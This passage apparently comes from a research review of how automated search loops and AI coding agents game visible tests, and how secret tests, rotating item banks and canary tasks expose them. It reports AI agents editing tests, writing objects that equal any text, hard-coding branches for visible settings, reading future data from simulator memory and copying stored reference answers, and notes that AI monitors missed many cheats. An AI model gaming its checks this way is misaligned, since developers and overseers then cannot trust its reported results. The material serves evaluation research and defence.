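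### Cheating or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is a very broad definition. Their own inspection of the programs suggests that most of the gap came from ordinary programming faults. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. For example, one database program handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that did not share information about columns. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the secret ones.

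This kind of gap can arise without any selection for bad programs. Suppose an honest program handles each feature correctly 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. It passes 90% of the tests that check one feature but only 73% of those that combine three, a gap of 17 points.

Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, shows something similar. Its developers checked it against a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, and nobody optimised it for SpecBench. It still passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the secret ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for AIDE's searches on the same task. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid code that a compiler should reject, such as a call that passes three numbers to a function that takes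 two. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so it did not reveal this problem to the model or its supervisors.

Visible tests that combine features should help if agents leave features unconnected because no visible test connects them. Zhao and colleagues added such tests and kept the secret tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task. It rose by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more conflicting demands, and it hardly changed on several other tasks. In those cases, the agents probably failed because the combined features were hard to get right, rather than because they were neglecting a skill they had.

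The objection therefore shows that "reward hacking" is the wrong label, but it does little to show that the visible score is reliable. The database program was unfinished rather than fraudulent, and it had the same perfect visible score as a finished one. A search loop that ranks variants by that score cannot identify the better program. The secret test can distinguish the two, but its result doesn't show whether a low-scoring variant is a cheat or an honest failure. A developer needs to know which, because an unfinished program may deserve more work while a lookup table should be thrown away.

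### Programs tuned to the settings they were tested on

In Gallego's search for faster graphics-chip programs, the evaluator returned so much detail that no bound could guarantee that the visible scores were reliable, so the secret test was the only dependable measurement. The study covered ten tasks from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, and used three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). In each round, the model rewrote the current best program, and the new version replaced it if it scored higher on three visible settings. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the best program once on a secret setting, such as a new problem size, a different number system or data with a different distribution. The cryptographic task descriptions required programs that worked for any setting, and no prompt encouraged cheating.

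Of the 65 completed searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the starting one on the visible settings. Sixteen of these wins (30%) did not carry over to the secret setting. The table shows five of them. A figure below 1 means the winning program was slower than the starting one.

| Task and model | Speed-up on visible settings | Speed-up on the secret setting | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
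| Checking a sum in a cryptographic proof (Opus 4.7) | 8.14× | 0.90× | A fast branch covered only the case that the visible settings used |
| Multiplication in a binary field (Opus 4.7) | 2.10× | 0.34× | A routine was fast when a thread used it 3 times and slow when it used it 15 times |
| Checking table lookups in a proof (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5× | Wrong answers | A constant was wrong in code that never ran during the search |
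| Sorting curve points into buckets (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6.87× | 1.02× | The method suited evenly spread data, and the secret data was skewed |
| Simulating waves in three dimensions (Opus 4.7) | 1.26× | 1.00× | The starting program already ran near the chip's limit |

In nine of the sixteen failures, as in the first two rows, the program ran well under the visible settings, but its code for other settings stayed slow. Of the other seven, two gave wrong answers on a code path the search had never run, three relied on a strategy that suited the visible data, and two were harmless cases like the wave simulation.

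The multiplication program shows why reading the code isn't always enough. Many of the winners contained an explicit check for a visible setting, which a simple text search would find, but this program had none. Over ten rounds, the model's recorded reasoning contained no mention of the secret mode. The search had rewarded speed only in the visible mode, so the program wasn't selected to stay fast in the secret one.

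A secret test must also measure the quantity the search is trying to improve. All nine programs tuned to visible settings gave correct answers on the secret setting. If Gallego had checked only for correctness on that setting, the test would have caught two of the sixteen failures.

Written rules were easy to get around. The sum-checking task's description forbade programs from fixing a setting's value in advance. The winning program complied by reading the value when it ran, then used that value to choose which code to run.

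### An accidental leak

Three of Gallego's twelve cryptographic task descriptions named the secret setting by mistake. The description of one hashing task said that the secret test would use a variant called SHAKE128, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's winning program contained a separate branch for that variant. Across the three tasks, four winners passed the secret test with code written for it, and the 37 wins that transferred include all four.

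Gallego then ran the three tasks again with each model, once with the original description and once with the secret setting removed from it. Four of the nine programs written from the original descriptions had a branch for the secret setting. When the setting was removed, the same models no longer wrote those branches. But the number of programs that passed the secret test barely changed, from seven of nine with the leak to eight of nine without it. On the hashing task, the secret setting used the same core calculation as the visible ones, so a general program was fast on it without a special branch.

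The leak seemed to matter most on a task where the secret setting needed different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program for that task was 2.31 times as fast as the starting one when the description revealed the secret value, and only 0.68 times as fast when it didn't. But each condition had just one run per model, and the other two models failed the same task with the leak and passed it without. The special branches disappeared when the leak was removed, which is fairly convincing evidence that the leak caused them, but the experiment is too small to show how much the leak changed the results.

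In a task based on chains of hashes, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for a secret setting even without the leak. The secret hash length was 32 bytes, and the program covered a range that included it because it is a standard length. GPT-5.5 tuned the code for every length, so the speedup of about 21 times on the secret setting was legitimate. But a less thorough program that covered only the standard values could also have passed, even though the setting was secret. Secret settings that avoided obvious choices worked better. Two simulation programs from GPT-5.5 had special code for grid sizes such as 256 and 1,024, which are powers of two, and Gallego caught them with grids of 192 and 1,536.

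### How far the chip results go

Gallego's study is small, with one type of chip, one search for each pair of task and model, and one secret setting per task. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% for the failure rate. Chance also partly determines which exploit a search finds. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one produced the same sound program, another failed the secret test by almost the same margin as before but for a different reason, and the third found no improvement.

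The causes of the failures are also open to some dispute. An AI model classified the failures, and Gallego checked its work. A second AI model, which could not see the first model's classifications, chose the same category in 15 of 21 cases and agreed on whether the program had gamed the test in 18.

Most of the wins were real. Of the 53, 37 (70%) transferred, and 33 (62%) did so without special code for a leaked setting. On the table-lookup task, where one program gave wrong answers, other searches found programs that were 4.8 to 27 times as fast even in a different number system. A search loop with a flawed visible score can still be well worth running if something separates the good third or two-thirds of its output from the rest.

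### Thirty-four variants were enough

The chip searches tried 10 to 15 variants each. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe another short search that made a visible score almost meaningless. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are expensive to test, so the researchers wanted to run an agent on only 32 of a benchmark's 107 tasks and predict its score on all 107 from the results. They asked a coding agent to find the best method for choosing the tasks and making the prediction, so each variant in this search was a method rather than an agent.

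The coding agent had the results of six AI models. To score a method, the evaluator fitted it to five of the models and predicted the score of the sixth. It did this six times, leaving out a different model each time. The average error was the method's visible score. A seventh model's results stayed secret throughout.

Over 34 methods, the search cut the visible error more than 200-fold, from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model rose slightly, from 3.90 points to 4.00, so the predictions had not actually improved.

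The visible error of 0.01 points should have raised suspicion by itself. One task out of 107 is worth nearly a whole point, so a method that sees only 32 tasks can hardly predict the total to within a hundredth of a point. The visible test was too small. It contained hundreds of individual results but only six models, and the coding agent could change both the choice of tasks and the formula until they fitted those six. The secret test had only one model, so it gives only a rough estimate of how well the final method works, but it is enough to show that the visible error did not reflect the method's real accuracy.

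### Searching over the software around a model

Developers now often use search loops to improve an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the AI model. The model itself stays the same. In each round, an AI model reads records of the agent's successes and failures and proposes changes to the harness. Researchers call this harness evolution, and in 2026 several teams tested whether the improvements carry over to new tasks.

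In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, ten for choosing the best harness and 34 for a secret test. They ran the search with three models. On the secret tasks, one model gained 1.2 points, one stayed level and one lost 1.4, and the average was 63.2% both before and after the search. With only 34 tasks, the secret test could easily have missed a true gain of a few points, but probably not a large one.

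In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to divide each visible gain into three parts: overfitting, extra computation and general improvement. To measure overfitting, they disable every shortcut they can find in the new harness and see how far its score drops. To measure the effect of extra computation, they give the original harness as much computation as the new one uses, for instance by letting it answer several times and take a vote. The remainder is an upper limit on general improvement, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

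One search raised a small model's score on 35 mathematics questions by 18 questions, or 51.4 percentage points. By this method, 14 of the 18 came from shortcuts and two from extra computation, and the other two might reflect a better harness. Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search program, and 21 of them had statistically significant visible gains. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, so at most about a third was general improvement. The results varied widely by benchmark. On a set of software-repair tasks, overfitting and extra computation together explained less than half of the gain.

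These percentages depend on what counts as a shortcut, which an AI agent decided with a human reviewer's approval. Some of these decisions are debatable. In a benchmark of simulated household chores, the search gave one harness a list of where objects are usually found, such as tomatoes on countertops. Ding and colleagues count this as overfitting, but tomatoes are often on countertops in real kitchens too.

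The team also tried the common safeguard of choosing the final harness by its score on a separate validation set. The search received the total score on that set but not the individual results. Compared with choosing by the visible score, this improved the secret score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other six. The average benefit was about 8 points on the household chores and the software repairs, and close to zero on the mathematics questions.

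Other results are more favourable to harness evolution. Wang and colleagues found large gains on unfamiliar video games, where Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could revise its own harness as it played. Each harness only had to work on the game the model was playing, so the gain didn't need to transfer. A secret test would have added nothing because the visible score was the real goal.

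Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Harness Compass*, 2026) kept the goal of transfer but restricted the search instead. Their system rejects any change that mentions a particular task or test, or that is triggered only by words found in particular tasks. In five rounds it raised GPT-5.4's success rate on a software-repair benchmark from 54% to 66%, and they report that the new harness also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. Such a filter can block obvious shortcuts before they spread. But Gallego's sum-checking program shows that a search can also satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, so the filter must still be backed up by a secret test.

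### Why human competitors did less damage

Long before language models could run these searches, machine-learning researchers worried that their tests were becoming unreliable, because thousands of people had tuned systems on the same few benchmarks for years. Two studies from 2019 suggest that this tuning did surprisingly little harm.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reviewed Kaggle competitions and found little severe overfitting. They compared the public score that contestants see throughout a competition with the final score, which is computed once on separate data and decides the ranking. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs identify what a photograph shows, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed, and those that had gained most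 on the old photographs gained even more on the new ones. If years of reuse had spoiled the old test, the later programs should have lost their advantage. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder.

The human results and the newer experiments measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. The 2019 studies used fresh items of the same kind to measure whether people overfit to a test by using it repeatedly. In SpecBench and Gallego's study, the secret tests deliberately differ from the visible ones, so they also expose programs that handle only the visible kind of task. The closest modern parallel to Kaggle is the search by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which fresh data of the same kind revealed severe overfitting after 34 attempts. But its visible test consisted of six models, while ImageNet's has 50,000 photographs.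 An automated search might have overfitted much less with a visible test that large.

Still, automated searches may not be as harmless as people were, and not only because they make more attempts. Kaggle contestants know that the final data will expose a trick, but a later test has no effect on a search loop unless the developers build that in. An image classifier also applies the same learned calculation to every photograph, whereas an agent that writes code can add a branch for one input in a single line. People usually understand what a competition is for, and many would be embarrassed to submit a table of answers, while AIDE just compared two scores and kept the higher one.

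### What a secret test can miss

A secret test catches an exploit only if the exploit stops working on that test. In the mathematics benchmark that Ding and colleagues used, many questions include an option stating that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 visible questions and was right every time. Three different search programs found this pattern. One wrote code to detect the option, another made it the default choice, and the third added an instruction to select it without solving the problem.

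The secret questions had the same flaw because they came from the same source. With its new harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 secret questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% looks like a respectable result in advanced mathematics unless someone scores the two groups separately.

On the household chores, the search went further. For the smallest model, it produced a 503-line program that followed fixed recipes, such as taking an object to the fridge whenever the task said to cool it, and never consulted the AI model. The program scored 100% on the visible tasks. Ding and colleagues had kept several types of task out of the visible set, but the new harnesses still scored nearly perfectly on the secret set. They suspect that Claude Opus 4.8, the model proposing the changes, had already learned the benchmark in training, which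 would mean the secret tasks weren't hidden from it.

Secret tests can also miss a bad program by luck. If a program gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, it has a 39% chance of passing 93 independent tests, the average number in a SpecBench task. An exploit that fails only on rare inputs is therefore likely to pass many secret tests, especially if the model that wrote it can guess what those tests usually contain.

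Jonathan Gabor and colleagues examined this weakness in 2025 with EvilGenie, a set of programming problems in which agents can tamper with the tests. They compared ways of detecting cheating, and according to Zhao and colleagues, AI judges did better than held-out tests. A held-out test checks only whether the output is right, so a program that cheats but gives the right outputs will pass. An AI judge can read the code and find a stored answer or an edited test file.

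## Replacing the test before the search learns it

Information that leaks from a secret test loses its value if developers replace the test items before the search has made much use of that information. Developers replace tests on fixed dates, after a set amount of use, or in every round of a search. Some use a program to generate new items whenever they need them.

### Replacement by the calendar

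LiveBench tests language models on reasoning, coding, mathematics, data analysis and language, and its organisers periodically publish new versions. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*, each version fixes a set of tasks and a scoring rubric, so users can compare models tested on the same version. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* documents a program that can run the test as it stood on a chosen release date. The program's maintainers warn that an update to the questions might break their code, for instance if a new type of task needs a different scoring method, so replacing questions may also mean revising the code that runs the test.

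LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and their publication dates. A tester can use only problems that appeared after a model's training ended, so the model can't have memorised them. The contests supply the problems for free, but they also determine their number and difficulty. *BenchEvolver* (2026) still used version 6, whose newest problems date from 2025. By then the best models solved over 90% of the problems on average and over 99% of the newest easy ones, so those easy problems did little to distinguish the models from one another.

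Both tests were created because models were being trained on the questions. Training takes months, but a search loop works much faster. At 500 variants an hour, the mail-order shop's loop would score 360,000 variants in the 30 days between monthly updates.

### Replacement after a set amount of use

For a search loop, it makes more sense to count uses than days. Gallego's leakage bound can turn a bank of test items into a budget of answers. Take a bank of N = 5,000 items, scores between 0 and 1, a margin of r = 0.05 and a failure chance of β = 0.05. Solving the bound for the number of bits gives

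k = 2Nr²/ln 2 − log₂(1/β) − 1 = 36.1 − 4.3 − 1 ≈ 30.

The bank supports about 30 comparisons that each reveal one bit. A search that makes 1,000 comparisons a day uses them up in about 43 minutes.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so the scores may still be accurate at the 31st comparison. Each time developers change banks, they can check whether the scores are still accurate by scoring the current best variant on both the old and new banks. With 5,000 items in each bank and an accuracy near 70%, a drop of more than about 1.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If several changes in a row show no such drop, developers can reasonably keep each bank for longer.

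Replacing the bank on a fixed count mainly reduces the number of items each variant has to answer. The guarantee still requires as many items overall. The table applies the bound to 1,000 comparisons, with a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure for the whole run.

| When the bank changes | Items each new variant answers | Items needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 139,000 | 139,000 |
| After every 25 comparisons | 5,000 | 200,000 |
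| After every comparison | 2,000 | 2 million |
| After every adopted change (20 in all) | 2,600 | 55,000 |

The second row allows 25 comparisons per bank rather than 30 because 40 banks share the 5% risk. Whenever the bank changes, the current best variant needs a new score because its old score came from different items.

The last row is low because a run of rejections hardly steers the search. Suppose the loop keeps one current best variant and the evaluator reports only whether a challenger beat it. Every answer between two adopted changes is then "no", so the loop proposes the same challengers it would have proposed if those answers had been set beforehand. These challengers therefore count as variants fixed in advance, which need far fewer items. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires fresh reference data after each adopted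 change. It adds that as an agent nears the maximum score, the remaining gains shrink and can be harder to certify.

The developers can also make a bank last longer by using it only for finalists. If the search makes its 1,000 daily comparisons on a visible test and sends only the day's best variant to the bank, the search receives one bit a day from the bank. The 30 answers then last a month, or ten days with three finalists a day. But an exploit can spread for up to a day before the bank exposes it.

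Gallego compares the problem with item-exposure control in computerised exams. Exam boards limit how often each question appears because candidates remember questions and pass them on. A search loop creates a similar risk by using the same test many times a day.

### New random items in every round

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) describes a search that changes its visible test every round. It draws 20 examples at random from a fixed pool, runs three agents on them and updates the agents' Elo ratings, which rise when an agent beats its rivals. A language model then uses the results to write a new agent. A trick that works on only one example is of little use if that example isn't drawn again.

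The pool itself stays the same, so a run uses up a larger share of a small pool. A typical run has about 21 rounds and draws 420 examples. One of the four benchmarks, a set of abstract puzzles, has a pool of only 400, and a run would draw about 65% of them at least once. For a benchmark of database queries with 6,601 examples, the figure is about 6%. The model that writes the agents also receives detailed results for every example drawn, so none of those examples stays hidden from it. Borthwick and colleagues kept a separate test set for the final scores.

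Small samples make the scores noisy. At 70% accuracy, the standard error on 20 examples is about 10 percentage points. In a calculation for three agents with true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one came first in only 45% of rounds, compared with 33% for picking at random. The ratings carry over from round to round, which averages out some of this noise.

RoboPhD beat two rival search methods on three of the four benchmarks with the same budget of 1,500 evaluations. But the methods differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that fresh samples were the reason.

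There is better evidence that scores on familiar tasks can mislead. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents draw lessons from tasks they had failed. The agents could then solve some of those tasks, but they rarely improved on unseen ones. Even when the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified by hand, the agents in four of five set-ups did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. If a search had scored these agents only on the old tasks, the repairs would have looked like general progress.

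### Items from a generator

A program that generates test items removes the limit of a fixed pool. In *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents improve themselves by playing six games. For four of them, a program builds each item from a template, a difficulty level and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices). In the farming game at difficulty *d*, the player starts with 200 units of cash, 2*d* + 2 kinds of crop, and 4*d* + 4 plots and days. The seed determines which crops are on offer, while the rules and scoring stay the same. Most of the work is in writing the generator and a method for finding good reference solutions. After that, new items take almost no effort. For the other two games, Xu and colleagues evaluated agents on five fixed tasks each.

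Another experiment compared fresh items directly with a repeated one. One version of a self-improving agent practised on a new random item each time, and another on the same item throughout. In a card-combat game, the agent with fresh items later scored 1.43 on unseen items of the same difficulty and 1.31 on harder ones, against 0.77 and 0.51 for the other agent. In an adventure game with hidden rules, both did badly. The agent with fresh items was slightly behind at the same difficulty (0.085 against 0.100) and ahead on harder items (0.082 against 0.017). Two games are too few to establish whether fresh items are better in general, but the difference in the combat game is large.

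A generator may produce fewer distinct items than it seems to. The easiest level of the benchmark's minesweeper game hides three mines on a five-by-five board, which allows only 2,300 layouts. A search that ran through 5,000 random boards would cover about 89% of those layouts. The hardest level, with 15 mines on a nine-by-nine board, has about 8 × 10¹⁵. The program rejects items with duplicate descriptions, but each description includes the seed, so two items with different seeds can still have the same board.

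### What new items don't change

New items from the same source have the same regularities, so the shop's returns-desk exploit would pass every new test built from the same mailboxes. Xu and colleagues found that results depend heavily on how a new test differs from the old one. They tested three self-improvement methods on six games, for 18 combinations. Agents improved in 16 combinations on fresh items of the same difficulty, in 14 on harder items, and in 9 on a different game that called for the same main ability. A developer who replaced only the seeds would have seen only the first figure.

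Gallego therefore recommends changing properties that a model can't look up or guess. In the chip experiments, that meant changing how the data was distributed, running the same code under a heavier load, or using arithmetic the search had never executed.

Changing the questions also doesn't fix a flaw in the scoring program. One of RoboPhD's benchmarks tests strategies for renting cloud computers, which are cheap when spare machines are available and expensive otherwise. During development, a rival search method that Borthwick and colleagues had adapted produced a strategy that read the future availability of cheap machines from the simulator's memory. It outscored every legitimate strategy, and would have done so on any new set of availability records. The researchers had to redesign the interface between the strategies and the simulator. RoboPhD and the third method never found the flaw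 in more than 20 preliminary runs, so a developer who used only those two would probably have missed it.

### Chatbot Arena

Luck can inflate a winner's score even when the test items are fresh. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type any question they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Their votes determine each model's rating. The prompts and votes are always new, so a model has no fixed list of questions to learn.

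*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) nevertheless found that a few large companies had tested many private variants on the site and published only the best results. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. To show that chance alone can change a ranking, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them.

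The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and that any developer could submit more models. They said they publish a rating only for the model a company releases, not simply the highest score from its tests. They also rejected the paper's simulations of the effect, arguing that real variants differ in quality, so the best score doesn't reflect luck alone.

Testing many variants does find better ones, as the reply points out, but the winner's rating is still biased because part of its lead is luck. The votes used to select the winner can't show how much. New votes collected after the selection can, as long as the published rating leaves out the old ones. New votes would not correct a preference that voters share, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, because the new voters would have it too. Checking for that would take a different kind of judge.

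### Comparing scores across versions

When a test changes, its difficulty usually changes as well. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents CUA-SEE, a system that rewrites tasks for agents that operate desktop software. It deliberately made the tasks harder over four rounds, and the average score of five unchanged agents fell from 60.6 in the first rewritten round to 47.5 in the fourth. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the agents had become worse. In a search loop, the opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an easier version of the test makes a useless change look like progress.

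Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions, called anchor items, in successive versions. If candidates taking the new version do as well as earlier candidates on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder, and the board can adjust the scores.

But the anchors stay in use while the rest of the test is replaced, so the search has more time to learn them. Suppose the shop's variants get 70% right on both the anchors and the other emails. By the next version, the search has learned the anchors, and the variants get 80% of them right but still only 70% of the new emails. The standard adjustment treats the 80% as a real improvement and the 10-point gap as a sign that the new emails are harder. It therefore raises the 70% to 80%, and the shop records a 10-point gain even though the variants haven't really improved.

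Developers can limit this by using each set of anchors in only two successive versions of the test, or by scoring only finalists on them. They can also keep an old variant, with its prompt and model frozen, and run it on every version. Exam boards can't do this because people learn or forget things between exams. The frozen variant should be one that the search never selected, such as the shop's original prompt, since a past winner may do worse on the new version because it was fitted to the old one.

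CUA-SEE combines two of these ideas. Each of its 100 tasks descends from one original task and must keep that task's central demand, and all five agents attempt every version. Researchers can therefore follow both the tasks and the agents from round to round, but the tasks are related rather than identical, so they can't serve as true anchors.

A single adjustment for difficulty also works only if a new version is harder for every model by about the same amount. In *BenchEvolver*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 83.7% of a set of hard LiveCodeBench problems and Qwen-3.7-Max solved 74.4%. On harder problems derived from them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 23.2% and Qwen-3.7-Max only to 58.6%. Because the ranking reversed, no single correction could make it the same on both versions.

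### Letting models write the tests

A bank that may last only 43 minutes needs a very fast supply of new items. Language models can write them, and *BenchEvolver* describes one of the more careful methods. It starts from a programming problem that current models already solve and works in this order:

1. A model changes the reference solution so that the new problem needs a substantially different algorithm.
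2. It writes a problem statement and test inputs to fit the new solution, and runs the solution to get the expected outputs.
3. The system checks the solution against a slow, simple program and a set of predicted answers, both produced from the statement alone.
4. Several models attempt the problem, and the system keeps it only if they fail more often than on the original.

Starting from the solution raised the share of accepted problems that were valid. That share was 97.7% for the full method, compared with 79.3% when the same model wrote the statement first. Across all the models and both benchmarks in the study, the full method's figure ranged from 88.9% to 98.2%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the problems were valid.

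At 90% validity, a bank of 5,000 items would contain about 500 bad ones. Some would only add noise. Others would mark a particular wrong answer as correct, and a search could raise its score by selecting variants that give that answer.

Choosing items for their difficulty can make this worse, because models also fail items that are broken. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate items are broken and every model fails them, while a tenth of the 980 sound items are hard enough to keep. The accepted set then has 98 sound items and 20 broken ones, so the broken share rises from 2% to 17%. The test writer is now also searching against an imperfect score, which it can raise by writing ambiguous questions. *BenchEvolver* reduces the risk by checking validity before difficulty, and its final benchmark leaves out problems that models solve less than 5% of the time.

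The checks are weaker when one model does every step. For scientific programming, where a slow and simple solver is rarely available, *BenchEvolver* has a model solve the new task from its statement and compares the result with the tests. The paper acknowledges that this solver may make the same numerical mistakes as the reference solution. When that happens, the tests will mark a correct program as wrong.

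CUA-SEE automates the scoring programs as well as the tasks, which introduces another source of error. Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgements on 400 runs and found 84% agreement overall, with the rate rising from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. Most of the disagreements they examined arose because the scoring program couldn't access part of the software's state, left some requirements unchecked or read the wrong field. The programs checked 92.5% of the tasks' individual requirements. An agent could ignore the other 7.5% without lowering its score, so a search using those scores wouldn't favour agents that met them.

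Tests written in response to particular agents could also measure only those agents' weaknesses. In the CUA-SEE study, three of the five agents guided the rewriting. From the first rewritten round to the fourth, those three lost 13.4 points on average, and the two that had no influence on the rewriting lost 12.7. The later tasks therefore seem to have become harder in general, not just for the agents that shaped them.

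Even automated task writing may be too slow for a fast search. CUA-SEE allows up to 45 minutes to write each task and by default writes three at a time, so a round of 100 tasks could take about 25 hours if every task used its full allowance. People are slower still. *BenchEvolver* had human evaluators review every problem generated for a new benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, and only 64 of 90 passed the final filters for quality and difficulty. At ten minutes an item, reviewing a bank of 5,000 would take more than 800 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take about 33 hours and, if 5% of the bank were bad, estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. Most of the bad items would stay in the bank, though.

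## Canary tasks that only a cheating variant should pass

A test item with a nonsensical reference answer can help detect cheating. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a suite of 47 contract-review cases, one of which required an agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal breach of policy. Nobody would reach that answer by reading the contract, so when some runs passed all 47 cases, the agents had probably seen the answers.

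Security engineers call a planted password a "canary token" when nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use points to an intruder. AI researchers now use "canary" for three things, and a hit means something different for each: marker strings that show whether a test entered a model's training data, tasks with a wrong or impossible reference answer, and tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut.

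### Marker strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text that test authors put in their files. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) explains that a model that reproduces the string has probably memorised part of the test, and that honest developers can use the string to filter the test out of their training data. The string does not stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

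*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same 28-character string in its public files and on every item of a private set. A model that reproduces the string may have trained only on the public files. If the model's developers never had access to those files, the private set has probably leaked.

A hit shows that the string reached the model, but not that the test items did. The model could have learned the string from the benchmark's paper, which prints it. The benchmark also looks for near matches, and a model could guess most of the string without having seen it, because 22 of the 28 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary" with hyphens.

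*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) replaces the string with a statistical pattern in the wording of the questions. The detection result has a probability of error, which can be as low as one in a million when a model has trained on the benchmark many times.

A search that changes only prompts or code doesn't retrain the model, so testing whether the model remembers a string can't show whether a particular variant cheated. But if the string appears in a variant's prompt or code, the search has probably copied something from the secret file.

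### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains programming tasks that no honest program can pass. The researchers took 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software repairs from SWE-bench, and had an AI model change the tests to contradict the written task. A one-off change alters a single expected answer. For example, from 10 to 20, only 12 and 18 are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones, so the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A conflicting change keeps the test with the right answer and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input.

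The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

This works only if the tasks are impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench test against the original, correct repair and against the unrepaired code, and discarded the task if either passed. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for the contest problems, which had no standard solutions.

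GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote an object that counts as equal to any text, or a function that counts its calls and changes its answer on the second. AI monitors that read the transcripts of successful cheats on SWE-bench caught only 42% to 65% of them, whereas the impossible tests catch every successful cheat by design.

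The instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. OpenAI's o3 cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when agents could flag a faulty task and stop. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

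A variant can pass a canary task without cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests.

ImpossibleBench may also be getting less useful for distinguishing between models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models on ImpossibleBench and found cheating rates of 78% to 100%. If nearly every variant passes a canary task, the results don't help identify which variants deserve a closer look.

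### Wahi's impossible case

The agents in Wahi's system could open folders containing earlier test results, including the reference answers. They listed the files, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it word for word. These runs scored 100% on the 47 contract cases. After Wahi removed the file tools and the stored results, the score fell to 68.1%. Scores on five other suites also fell, from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

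Wahi's design now deliberately includes an impossible case in each suite. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result or adopts the variant. This canary can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated, because it doesn't depend on how the agent got the answers. Checking the impossible case itself is probably better than checking the total score, since a variant that copied most of the answers but got another case wrong would score below 100% and avoid the audit.

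The canary detects only stolen answers. It would probably have missed the prompt that raised its score by using words the judge favoured. Wahi's automatic checks intervened 13 times in about 50 rounds of search across ten suites. Only one intervention came from a canary, while six reversed changes that had lowered the measured pass rate.

Wahi's later paper recommends reporting canaries separately from the ordinary score. Otherwise, passing the canary in a suite of 47 would add 2.1 points and help the cheating variant survive. The search should also keep canaries out of its feedback to the model that rewrites the prompt. That model might try to fix the "failure" by adding a rule about full stops, much as Wahi's search deleted correct compliance rules to agree with a corrupted label. A variant with such a rule would pass the canary without opening the answer file. The later paper also lists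 coincidence, ambiguous wording and bugs in the evaluator as possible innocent causes of a pass.

### A task with nothing to learn

Another way to make a task impossible is to remove anything an agent could learn. In one *BAITBENCH* task (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents must predict random labels, so no honest method can do better than 50% except by luck. The agents can run an evaluator on a public test as often as they like, and a hidden test then shows whether any gain was real.

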